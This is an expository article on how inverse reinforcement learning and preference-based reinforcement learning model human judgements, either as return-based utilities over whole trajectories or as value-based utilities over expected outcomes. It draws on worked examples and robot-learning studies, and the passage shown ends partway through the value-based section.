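# Return-based and value-based utilities in inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

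## Returns, values and learning goals from behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible over time. The reward is a number given at each step by a rule that somebody has to write. This is easy for chess, where a win can earn 1, a loss -1 and a draw 0. Writing the rule is much harder for a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples that Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow from earlier work.

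Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn the goal from people, who can demonstrate the task or say which of two attempts is better. The learner receives behaviour or judgements instead of numbers, so its designers have to assume something about what the person is scoring. The person may be scoring the whole course of events, in which case the score is a return-based utility. Or the person may be scoring a situation or a decision by its expected consequences, in which case the score is a value-based utility. A value-based utility also depends on how the agent will act from then on, because its actions affect what can be expected.

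### Decision processes and returns

Nearly all work on this subject describes a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states $S$, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions $A$;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $r(s, a, s')$, the number earned on that step;
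- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Many authors write the reward as $r(s,a)$. The longer form also covers cases where the same action can give different rewards by chance.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a complete sequence of states and actions, from a start state to the end of an episode:

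$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_{n-1}, a_{n-1}, s_n).$$

A segment is a part of a trajectory, often only a few steps long, of the sort that researchers show to people for comparison. Neither contains any rewards, since in the learning problems below the reward function is the missing piece. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of the rewards along it:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

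With $\gamma = 1$ this is a plain sum, a common choice for tasks that end after finitely many steps. In *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) found that every surveyed method that adds up per-step scores used $\gamma = 1$, on the grounds that a person comparing trajectories should not have to think about discounting.

How likely a trajectory is depends on the policy. If $\mu(s_0)$ is the probability of starting in $s_0$, then

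$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\tau) = \mu(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{n-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

$\pi$ appears here but not in the formula for the return. The policy affects which trajectories tend to occur, but a trajectory's return is the same no matter which policy produced it.

### State values, action values and advantages

A value is an average of returns, and the policy does enter into it. The state value is the expected return from state $s$ if the agent follows $\pi$:

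$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G \mid s_0 = s\right].$$

The action value is the expected return if the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[G \mid s_0 = s, a_0 = a\right] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\right].$$

The difference between the action value and the state value, $Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$, is the advantage of the action. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, uses chess to explain all three. The state value is how good a position is for a player with a fixed style, the action value is how good it is given a particular next move, and the advantage is how much better that move is than the player's usual play.

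An optimal policy is one whose state value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. There may be several, but they all share the same values, for which the usual symbols are $V^*$ and $Q^*$. The optimal advantage is then

$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s).$$

An action's advantage can be positive or negative under an ordinary policy, but the optimal advantage is never positive because no action improves on optimal play. It is zero for the best actions and negative for the rest, so it measures how much expected return the agent loses by not taking a best action.

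The action with the higher immediate reward can have the lower value, as in Rawat's engine-replacement problem. An engine is either good or worn, and in each period the owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and half the time the engine wears out. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2 and leaves it worn. Replacing an engine costs 0.5 and always gives a good one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy is to keep a good engine and replace a worn one, and the optimal state values are about 5.34 (good) and 4.31 (worn). For a worn engine, keeping has the higher immediate reward, 0.2 against -0.5. But the optimal action value of keeping it is $0.2 + 0.9 \times 4.31 \approx 4.08$, against 4.31 for replacing it, so keeping has an optimal advantage of about -0.23. A person comparing the two actions would therefore favour keeping the worn engine if they judged by immediate reward,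 but replacing it if they judged by action value.

Action values also depend on the discount factor. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses a column of three ordinary states between two end states, with a reward of 1 for entering the bottom one, the goal, and no reward elsewhere. With $\gamma = 0$, only the last step into the goal has any value. With $\gamma = 1$, moving up from the middle state is worth as much as moving down, because the agent can still reach the goal afterwards and the delay does not reduce the reward's value. With $\gamma = 0.9$, going straight down from the middle is worth 0.9 and a detour upwards first is worth $0.9^3 \approx 0.73$, so the shortest path is best. An action's value therefore depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities, the later policy and the discount factor, and a person who rates an action by its value has to make assumptions about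 all four.

### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an MDP that lacks a reward function, together with trajectories from a demonstrator, usually called "the expert", and finds a reward function that accounts for the expert's behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour; many later methods allow for noisy or imperfect experts. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a team fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. The resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16–24%. Travellers did not have to state how they weigh traffic against distance or scenery, because the team could infer this from their routes. The main difficulty is that many reward functions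 fit the same behaviour. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. Each method therefore needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates.

Preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons to find a policy that agrees with a person's preferences as far as possible. In the usual loop, as Wirth and colleagues describe it, the algorithm generates trajectories, a person says which of two she prefers, and the algorithm uses the answers to improve its policy and generate new trajectories. Some methods search for the policy directly. Others first fit a classifier that predicts which of two actions the person would prefer in a given state, or a utility function that gives a number to each trajectory or step, and derive the policy from that.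 People can also compare two states, or two actions in the same state. Wirth and colleagues consider action comparisons demanding because the expert has to know what each action is likely to lead to, whereas someone comparing whole trajectories can see how things turned out.

Inverse reinforcement learning and preference-based learning are closely related. One can read a demonstration as a set of implicit comparisons in which the expert prefers the demonstrated trajectory to all others, and some methods use this reading to handle both problems. The practical difference is that in preference-based learning the algorithm supplies the trajectories, so it can get feedback on behaviour that no expert has demonstrated.

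### From scores to choices

People are not perfectly consistent, so researchers usually treat a preference as a random event whose probability depends on the scores of the two options. Let $u(A)$ and $u(B)$ be those scores, whatever they turn out to measure. The standard formula for the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$ is the logistic rule:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(A) - u(B))}} = \frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}}.$$

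Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Economists and psychologists call it the Luce-Shepard choice rule (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*), and machine-learning researchers often describe it as a Boltzmann distribution over the two options. When the scores are equal, each option has a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88% and a lead of 5 to more than 99%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to both has no effect, but doubling both makes the choices more consistent. Some authors divide the scores by a temperature $\sigma$ to control this consistency separately. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring option approaches 100%.

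Rawat and Rust trace one justification for the formula to McFadden's 1973 work in the economics of choice. Suppose that a random shock, which the person feels but an observer cannot see, raises or lowers each option's score, and that the person picks the option with the higher total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the choice probabilities are exactly logistic. With more than two options, each option's probability is proportional to $e^{u/\sigma}$, which is the softmax rule. On this reading the randomness need not be error, because the person always picks what is best at that moment and only the observer is uncertain.

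The model is then fitted by a routine search for the reward function that makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The choice of score $u$ remains open. Knox and colleagues compare preference models that are fitted in the same way and differ only in how they compute the preference probabilities. They find that the choice of model affects both how well it predicts human answers and how good the resulting policies are.

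### The safe-or-risky task

A very small task, which Knox and colleagues use in one of their proofs, is enough to show the difference between the two kinds of score. The agent makes a single decision in the start state, and then the episode ends. The safe action gives a reward of 0, while the risky action gives +11 or -10 with equal chance.

There are three possible trajectories, with returns 11, 0 and -10. There are only two actions, and their values are

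$$Q(\text{risky}) = 0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0.5, \qquad Q(\text{safe}) = 0.$$

The agent makes no decisions after the first step, so these action values are the same under every policy. The value of the start state does depend on the policy, because an agent that takes the risky action with probability $p$ has an expected return of $0.5p$. The highest action value is 0.5, so the optimal advantage is zero for the risky action and -0.5 for the safe action.

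| Trajectory | Return | Value of the action taken | Optimal advantage of the action taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky, lucky | 11 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | -0.5 |
| Risky, unlucky | -10 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two judges who both know the odds and the payoffs can still rank the choices differently. The first scores outcomes, so she ranks the lucky gamble first, the safe choice second and the unlucky gamble last. The second scores decisions, so he ranks both gambles equally, because the agent made the same sensible decision in each, and puts the safe choice below them.

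The judges disagree most clearly about the unlucky gamble and the safe choice. If both follow the logistic rule, the first prefers the safe trajectory with a probability of about 99.995%, because it scores that trajectory 10 points higher. The second prefers the unlucky gamble with a probability of 62%, because it scores the gamble half a point higher. When comparing the two gambles, the first judge almost always picks the lucky one, while the second is equally likely to pick either. A learner that treats the second judge's answers as judgments of outcomes would conclude that losing 10 is slightly better than breaking even.

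Whether the second judge is the rational one depends on what question the judges are answering. The first judge correctly answers "Which of these would you rather have happen?", but a learner goes wrong if it treats her answers as advice about which action to take. Knox and colleagues mention the lottery ticket, which is a poor purchase on average but looks excellent to anyone who scores only the winning draw. They suspect that people can give either kind of judgement, and that training or the interface used to collect preferences can influence which kind they give.

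## Utilities defined on whole trajectories

Most early preference-learning methods assume that people judge a trajectory by how it turned out. Someone might therefore rank a gamble that paid off above a safe choice. These methods give each complete trajectory a score, fit the scores to a person's comparisons, and look for a policy whose trajectories score well. They differ in what the score can depend on, which largely determines how the learner can find a good policy afterwards.

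### Three places to put the score

Suppose a person watches two runs of a robot, each a thousand steps long, and prefers one of them. Her answer leaves open which of the steps earned the preference. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, and Wirth and colleagues use it to sort utilities into three kinds:

- A value-based utility gives a number to a state, which stands for the long-term outcome to expect from there under an optimal policy. The person compares states, and she has to work out the consequences herself before she answers.
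- A return-based utility gives a number to the trajectory as a whole. Nobody works out which step mattered.
- A reward-based utility gives a number to each action in each state for its immediate quality, and the trajectory's score is the sum. The algorithm has to divide the credit for a preference among the steps.

The usual form of a return-based utility is a weighted sum of features:

$$U(\tau) = \theta \cdot \psi(\tau) = \sum_k \theta_k \, \psi_k(\tau).$$

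The features $\psi_k(\tau)$ are numbers that describe the trajectory, such as its duration or its closest approach to an obstacle. The weights $\theta_k$ are what the algorithm learns. A comparison of $\tau_1$ with $\tau_2$ bears on the weights only through the difference $\theta \cdot (\psi(\tau_1) - \psi(\tau_2))$, which should be positive if the person preferred $\tau_1$. Once the learner has the weights, it looks for the policy with the highest expected utility:

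$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \Pr_\pi}\left[U(\tau)\right].$$

As with an ordinary return, the policy enters through the expectation alone.

Fitting the comparisons well does not guarantee a good policy. Wirth and colleagues point out that the link between error in fitting the comparisons and error in the policy is unclear in general, because the transition probabilities constrain the policy but not the utility. A utility can rank the recorded trajectories perfectly and still misrank those that a new policy would produce.

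### Additive and non-additive utilities

Some features are themselves sums over steps. If $\psi(\tau) = \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t)$, then

$$U(\tau) = \theta \cdot \sum_t \phi(s_t, a_t) = \sum_t \theta \cdot \phi(s_t, a_t),$$

which is an undiscounted return with the reward function $r(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The utility is then additive, and this is the survey's reward-based case. Other features do not split up like this. An example that matters below is the share of its time that a robot spends in a certain group of states.

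Say a robot is either near a wall (W) or in the open (O) at each step, and the person's utility is the share of steps near the wall. Let $w$ and $o$ be the per-step rewards for W and O that are supposed to reproduce this utility.

| Trajectory | Share of time near the wall | Sum of per-step rewards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 1 | $w$ |
| W, W | 1 | $2w$ |
| W, O | 1/2 | $w + o$ |
| W, W, O, O | 1/2 | $2w + 2o$ |

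W and WW have the same utility, so $w = 2w$ and $w$ must be zero. WO and WWOO also have the same utility, so $w + o$ must be zero, and therefore $o$ is zero too. The rewards in every trajectory then sum to zero, but the person prefers W to WO. So no choice of per-step rewards can reproduce the person's ranking.

The problem arises because trajectories vary in length. If every trajectory had $H$ steps, a reward of $1/H$ for each step near the wall would give exactly the share of time spent there. Varying lengths also prevent weighted time shares from reproducing a reward of -1 on every step, the standard way to encourage an agent to finish quickly. Time shares always add up to 1, so a weight of -1 on every group of states gives each trajectory a utility of -1, regardless of its length.

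Maxima are not additive over steps, even when all trajectories are equally long. Suppose a robot carries a cup of coffee for two steps, and the utility is 1 if the cup stays level throughout and 0 if it tips at all. Tipping at either step alone lowers the utility by 1. Tipping at both also lowers it by 1, but a sum of per-step penalties would lower it by 2. Nonlinear functions of the return, which can express attitudes to risk, are non-additive for a similar reason.

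Whether a trajectory utility is additive depends, however, on how the states are described. If the state records whether the cup has already tipped, the designer can give a reward of 1 at the end of a run without a tip. Any trajectory utility can be made additive in this way if the state contains the entire history, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. With 10 ordinary states, 4 actions and 20 steps, there are up to $40^{20}$, or about $10^{32}$, histories.

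Terminology varies between papers. Wirth and colleagues use "return-based" mainly for utilities that have not been broken down into steps. *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2025) uses "return utility" for the additive case, where the utility is the sum of per-step rewards. Below, "return-based" covers every utility of a whole trajectory, and each is labeled "additive" or "non-additive" where the distinction matters.

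### What a learner gains and loses by not assigning credit

A method that scores whole trajectories can accommodate a person who cares about their overall shape. She may dislike jerky movement, or mind only the worst moment. She may also know things that the robot's sensors miss, and so see a difference between two moments that are identical in the robot's data. Splitting her utility into per-step rewards assumes that her judgement of a step depends only on the recorded state and action. Wirth and colleagues warn that the split is error-prone when that assumption fails.

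Most of reinforcement learning does not apply to a utility defined only on whole trajectories, because its standard algorithms compute action values recursively and need a reward at each step. Without per-step rewards, the learner has to treat the policy as a black box. It runs the policy from start to finish, scores the run, changes the policy and tries again. A run of 2,000 steps then yields one number instead of 2,000. Per-step rewards also carry over more easily to a new task, since they do not depend on how the old environment worked.

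Scoring whole trajectories still leaves some credit assignment problems. If two trajectories start in different states, the person may prefer one only because it started in a better state. In 2017, Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle such comparisons, and most methods started all trajectories from the same state.

Wirth and Fürnkranz tried an intermediate approach in 2013. For states that occur in both trajectories, their algorithm estimates how likely each action there was to be responsible for the preference. A second version assumes that every step contributed equally. This assumption reduces the number of comparisons the algorithm needs, but it is wrong for a task in which one bad step ruins the run.

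### Ranking a robot's demonstrations

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) was motivated by swarms of small robots, for which good simulators were unlikely to exist soon and nobody could demonstrate what a single robot should do. An expert can still say which of two runs looks better. In each iteration, the robot runs a policy and the expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The algorithm then fits a utility to the rankings and searches for the next policy to show the expert.

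The features come from the robot's log of sensor and motor readings. Each reading that differs by more than a threshold $\varepsilon$ from all stored readings starts a new cluster, and a trajectory's features are the share of time it spends in each cluster. No engineer has to decide in advance what is relevant, which is useful because a robot of this type cannot measure, say, its distance from the goal.

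To fit the weights, the algorithm uses a ranking support vector machine. It asks that the preferred trajectory outscore the other by at least 1 and charges for any shortfall:

$$L(\theta) = \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \theta \cdot (\psi(\tau_1) - \psi(\tau_2))\bigr),$$

with a further penalty that keeps the weights small. The search for new policies is evolutionary. The policy is a small neural network with 121 weights, the algorithm makes seven random variations of the current best one, runs them all, and keeps the winner. Its criterion is the learned utility plus a bonus for visiting different clusters from earlier runs. The bonus is necessary because a cluster that has never occurred in a ranked run has a weight of zero, so the utility alone gives the search no reason to go there.

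The tests were run in simulation, and a program stood in for the expert. In a maze where this program preferred runs that came closer to the goal or got there sooner, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. The same evolutionary search took 140 when it consulted the expert about every candidate instead of using a learned utility. When two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, learning a utility reduced the number of demonstrations about tenfold. The choice of features was crucial, since a utility fitted to the network's weights rather than to the resulting behaviour brought no reduction. Learning a utility is also not worthwhile on every task. On a 4-by-4 grid, a search that only looked for new behaviour found an optimal policy after about 20 demonstrations, compared with 30 for the preference learner.

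All runs in the maze lasted 2,000 steps, so the time shares are additive, and dividing a cluster's weight by 2,000 gives a per-step reward. This is presumably why Wirth and colleagues list the paper under both the return-based and the reward-based heading. Akrour and colleagues distinguish these weights from state values. A learner's estimate of a state's optimal value can only rise as the learner discovers better policies, whereas a cluster's weight can also fall, because it reflects how runs that visited the cluster compare with the others the expert has seen so far. For example, a cluster that looks promising early in training may later be visited only by mediocre runs.

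Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, kept the features and the loss but replaced the exploration bonus with an estimate of which demonstration would be most useful to show. Many weight vectors $\theta$ are consistent with the answers so far. For each candidate trajectory $\tau$, the ideal criterion is

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max\bigl(U_\theta(\tau),\, U_\theta(\tau_{\text{best}})\bigr)\right],$$

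the utility that the person can expect to have in hand after choosing between the candidate and the best trajectory so far. A candidate that might be much better scores well, even if it might also be worse, since the person can always keep the old one. The average is too expensive to compute, so the algorithm fits the support vector machine twice, once as if the candidate had won and once as if it had lost, and weights the two results by how easily each fits the earlier answers.

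*APRIL* compared its method with inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems, again with simulated experts. One was to choose monthly drug doses for a cancer patient to keep tumour size and toxicity low after a year. The other was the mountain car, in which a car has to reach the top of a hill. The method matched the performance of inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons on both problems. Inverse reinforcement learning needed 2 rounds on the cancer problem and 7 on the mountain car, but it started from a complete expert demonstration, whereas each comparison supplies a single bit of information. A general-purpose optimiser did not match inverse reinforcement learning on either problem.

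The mountain-car runs stopped when the car reached the top, so their lengths varied and the time shares were non-additive. Time shares cannot represent a uniform penalty per step, which would be the natural reward for this task. The algorithm must have succeeded because the time shares also differ between quick and slow runs.

### Correcting and ranking arm movements

Non-additive utilities suit robot arms because people judge the whole movement. In *Learning Trajectory Preferences for Manipulators via Iterative Improvement*, Jain, Wojcik and colleagues (2013) taught a two-armed Baxter robot to move groceries across a checkout. Heavy items should not pass over fragile ones, a knife should stay away from people, and a cup should stay upright.

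One part of their score adds up how close the carried object is to other objects at each point of the trajectory, with separate weights for pairs of properties such as "sharp" and "fragile". The other part uses 75 features, most of which are not sums over steps. They include the highest and lowest positions of the wrist and elbow in each third of the trajectory, the object's greatest tilt, and the strength of slow and fast oscillations. The oscillation features distinguish a smooth movement from a shaky one even if both pass through similar positions.

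The interaction goes as follows:

1. The robot samples a set of feasible trajectories with a random-tree planner and ranks them by the current score.
2. The user accepts the top one or supplies something better, either by clicking on a lower-ranked trajectory or by pushing the arm to a better position.
3. The algorithm adds to the weights the difference in features between the user's trajectory $\bar\tau$ and its own proposal $\tau$, so that $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \psi(\bar\tau) - \psi(\tau)$.

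The user only has to provide a small improvement, not an ideal movement, which is hard to demonstrate on an arm with many joints. The method also needs no policy search. Because the arm's surroundings are known and it moves as planned, the robot can choose a trajectory directly, and the objective contains no expectation.

Jain and colleagues measure performance by regret, which here means the average gap, in the user's true score, between the best possible trajectory and the one the robot proposed, rather than the regret of a segment. If each correction closes on average at least a fixed fraction of that gap, the average regret falls at the same rate as it would if the user had supplied perfect trajectories. In tests on 16 checkout tasks, the robot learned good movements from a few corrections and also did well on tasks it had not seen. A follow-up, *Learning Preferences for Manipulation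 Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016), used a PR2 robot as well. Since the first proposals could be far from acceptable, users watched them in a simulator before the robot moved near people.

A linear score cannot express a rule such as "stay clear of obstacles, and beyond that be quick". *Learning Cost Functions For Motion Planning From Human Preferences* (Gritsenko and Berenson, 2014) therefore uses a decision tree instead. The task was to take a wheel off a car and put it down, and the trajectories were initially described by three features: duration, distance to obstacles and the length of the wheel's path. People compared videos of two movements at a time, and a sorting algorithm turned their answers into a full ranking. Gritsenko and Berenson then trained one type of tree to predict a trajectory's quality class and another to predict its rank on a scale from 0 to 1. All three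 features are sums over the movement, so the non-additivity comes from the thresholds in the tree.

The trees recovered an artificial rule of this kind almost perfectly from 10,000 examples. With 32 trajectories ranked by people, the trees assigned 90.6% of training examples to the correct one of four classes, but only 68.75% of held-out examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. Eight of the ten mistakes on held-out examples were off by one class. The gap between training and held-out accuracy suggests that 32 examples are too few for such a flexible model. The experiment tested only prediction and did not use the trees to plan new movements.

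### Scoring the controller directly

Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, define a utility without any trajectory features. Their robot hands a water bottle to a person who may be sitting, walking or running. The utility $U(s, \omega)$ depends on the speed $s$ of the person's hand and on seven controller settings $\omega$, such as the stiffness of the arm and how readily the fingers let go. Wirth and colleagues class this as return-based, since $s$ and $\omega$ together stand in for the trajectory. Strictly speaking, the utility is assigned to the controller settings at a given hand speed, so differences between runs with the same $s$ and $\omega$ are treated as noise.

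The utility function is a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model which assumes that similar inputs have similar scores and which keeps track of its own uncertainty. People could compare two handovers or rate one from 1 to 10. For comparisons the model uses a close relative of the logistic rule,

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{u(A) - u(B)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ the amount of noise in the answers. Ratings enter as noisy measurements of the same utility. Both kinds of feedback go into one convex optimisation problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

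To improve the controller, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over settings for each hand speed. It draws many settings from the distribution, predicts their utilities with the model instead of trying them on the robot, and shifts probability towards those with high predictions. It also limits how far the distribution can move in one update. Using predictions makes black-box search practical here, and Kupcsik and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced the number of real experiments by up to a factor of 100. In preliminary experiments, the robot learned to hand over the bottle naturally and to adapt to the person's movement. Wirth and colleagues thought the results suggested that mixing ratings with comparisons helps, but wanted more tests with people before drawing a conclusion.

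This works well with seven settings, but it would hardly work for a neural network with millions of weights, where similar weights can lead to very different behaviour, as *APRIL* also stresses.

### The turn to additive neural rewards

The methods so far rely on someone choosing a short list of features or settings. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, dropped this requirement and returned to the additive form:

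$$U_\theta(\tau) = \sum_t U_\theta(s_t, a_t),$$

where $U_\theta(s,a)$ is now a deep neural network. The sum goes into the logistic rule, and training fits the network to the recorded preferences in the usual way. Because the result is a number for each step, it can take the place of the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used two standard algorithms of the time that adjust a neural policy directly, trust region policy optimisation and advantage actor-critic.

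The person compared short segments instead of full trajectories, which made her task easier but also means that the sum covers only what happens inside the segment. According to Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2022), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, the capacity of the neural network made harder robotics tasks and Atari games possible. Wirth and colleagues, writing in the same year as Christiano, already noted that scalability had improved greatly but that many more preferences were needed.

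Additivity also lets a learner relabel individual steps, which it could not do with only trajectory scores. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe a later method that stores all the agent's past experience and relabels every step with new rewards whenever the utility changes. In their review, they also report that both this method and the earlier one did well in a benchmark with simulated experts only when the expert made no errors, and performed considerably worse when the expert's answers were noisy.

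The additive form became dominant because it allowed large neural networks and standard algorithms, but its success doesn't show that people's preferences are additive. Theorists still study non-additive utilities, and some can be learned. Abdelkareem and colleagues describe an algorithm for utilities that are linear in $d$ trajectory features, whose total shortfall against the optimal policy grows only with about the square root of the number of episodes. Computing the best policy for such a utility is harder, and Drago and colleagues describe it as still intractable in general.

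### When an optimal policy exists

In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) study when an optimal policy exists, starting from preferences without assuming a utility. A policy and an environment together produce a probability distribution over trajectories, and the person has preferences between these distributions. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, it leads to a distribution at least as good as any other policy's.

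An optimal policy may not exist even if the person can compare any two distributions and her preferences never go in circles. In one counterexample, a coin flip decides what the agent observes at each step, and the agent can choose whether to press a button. Suppose a person wants as many presses as possible if the run is certain to begin with heads, no press, heads, and as few as possible otherwise. At the start, that beginning is not yet certain, so the best plan is never to press. But if the run does begin that way, the best next action is to press, so no policy is best at both moments.

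The missing condition is consistency. If $B$ is at least as good as $A$, then mixing each of them with the same third prospect $C$ must not reverse the order:

$$A \preceq B \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha A + (1-\alpha) C \preceq \alpha B + (1-\alpha) C \quad \text{for all } 0 < \alpha < 1.$$

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that, with this condition added, a deterministic optimal policy always exists when there are finitely many steps, observations and actions. To check that a policy is optimal, we only need to compare it, at every possible history, with taking one different action and then returning to the policy.

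Expected utility satisfies consistency whatever the utility function, so every return-based utility, additive or not, has an optimal policy in this setting. Additive and non-additive utilities differ in how much history an optimal policy needs. With per-step rewards in a Markov decision process, some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the time. In the coffee example, if the robot's utility depends only on whether the cup tips at all, the robot may as well take the quick, shaky route after the first spill. Its best action therefore depends on whether the cup has already tipped, as well as on the arm's current position.

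Some preferences admit an optimal policy although no utility function can express them. For example, a person might rank prospects by expected utility when they carry no chance of catastrophe, and rank all other prospects below these, by their chance of catastrophe alone. If she prefers one safe prospect to another, and each is mixed with the same small chance of catastrophe, she is indifferent between the two mixtures. An expected-utility maximiser would still prefer the mixture containing the better prospect. Her preferences are nevertheless consistent, because mixing turns a strict preference into a tie without reversing it.

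### When per-step rewards are enough

Colaço Carr and colleagues also characterise the preferences that per-step rewards can express. The person must care only about how often, on average, each action occurs in each kind of situation, with earlier occurrences counting more if she discounts. Her preferences over these frequencies must also satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. This fits the time-share example, where the shares became additive once all trajectories had the same length.

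It also gives a simple test, which the coffee cup example fails. One policy keeps the cup level in half of its runs and tips it at both steps in the other half. Another tips the cup exactly once in every run, equally often at the first and second step. The first policy delivers a full cup half the time and the second never does, but the chance of a tipped cup at each step is 50% under both, so they have the same expected return under any per-step reward.

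For such cases Drago and colleagues ask how much is lost by using rewards anyway. They begin a step earlier, with a bare ranking of trajectories, because a ranking leaves open how much better one trajectory is than the next. Suppose there are three trajectories, from best to worst, and two policies:

| | Best | Middle | Worst | Expected utility with scores 4, 2, 0 | Expected utility with scores 4, 2, -2 |
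| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Policy 2 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

Both sets of scores agree with the ranking, but they favour different policies. One policy is better under every set of scores that agrees with the ranking only if, for each $n$, it is at least as likely as the other to produce one of the $n$ best trajectories. Policy 2 is more likely to produce the best trajectory, but policy 1 is more likely to produce one of the best two, so the ranking alone does not determine which policy is better. Methods based on the logistic rule infer the size of the gap between scores from how consistently people answer, so their results depend heavily on the assumed form of the noise.

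Drago and colleagues also allow for people who sometimes cannot compare two trajectories. The utility then needs several components, and one trajectory counts as better only if it scores at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Finding the smallest number of components that can represent the preferences is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm for it is unlikely to exist.

One method converts a utility to rewards by first scaling the utility so that the worst trajectory scores 0 and the best scores 1. It then chooses the scores and per-step rewards together to minimise the sum of squared differences between each trajectory's score and its total reward, while keeping the scores consistent with the ranking. If the remaining error $\eta$ is zero, rewards can represent the preferences exactly. Otherwise, if the person can rank all trajectories, optimising the rewards instead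 of the utility lowers expected utility by at most $2\sqrt{\eta}$.

The coffee cup example has four trajectories if actions are ignored. The utility is 1 for the trajectory that keeps the cup level and 0 for the other three. The best-fitting rewards add up to 0.75 for no tips, 0.25 for one tip and -0.25 for two. Each total differs from the true utility by 0.25, so $\eta = 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$ and the guaranteed limit on the loss is 1, the entire range of the utility. The actual loss can also be substantial, because both policies from the test above have an expected total reward of 0.25 but their true expected utilities are 0.5 and 0. A learner choosing between them by reward might pick either.

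The limit gets weaker as tasks grow, because $\eta$ adds up errors over all possible trajectories. With 1,000 trajectories, an error of 0.02 on each gives $\eta = 0.4$ and a limit of about 1.26, which rules nothing out. The optimisation problem also has one variable for every trajectory, so nobody could solve it directly for a task of realistic length. With the current theory, a designer can determine exactly when additive rewards are safe, but has little guidance on how much damage they do when they are only approximately right.

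## Utilities defined on expected future outcomes

A value-based utility models a person's judgement of a state or an action by its expected long-term outcome. For example, a chess player can often tell that one position is better than another long before either game ends, by judging what each position is likely to lead to.

### Scoring states

In the version that Wirth and colleagues define in their survey, a person compares two states on the assumption that the agent will act optimally from then on. The learner usually fits a weighted sum of state features,

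$$U(s) = \theta \cdot \phi(s),$$

so that the preferred state gets the higher score. It can use the same loss functions as for trajectories, with $\phi(s_1) - \phi(s_2)$ in place of the difference in trajectory features. The agent then takes the action with the best expected next state:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s').$$

Looking one step ahead is enough because $U$ already summarises everything later. The agent does need to know the transition probabilities, though.

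The formula also leaves out the reward for the step itself. This doesn't matter in a game whose only reward is the final result, but it leads to the wrong choice in the engine-replacement problem, where a good engine has a value of about 5.34 and a worn one 4.31. Replacing an engine guarantees a good one next period, for a next-state value of 5.34, while keeping a good engine gives an average next-state value of 4.83, so following the rule would mean replacing a good engine in every period. With the immediate rewards included, keeping a good engine has a value of 5.34 and replacing it 4.31, so keeping it is better.

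Random outcomes cause another difficulty, because comparisons without noise reveal only the order of the states. As with rankings of trajectories, this order does not determine whether a gamble between the best and worst states is better than reaching a middle state for certain. The order is enough to choose a move in a board game where the player knows exactly which position each move produces.

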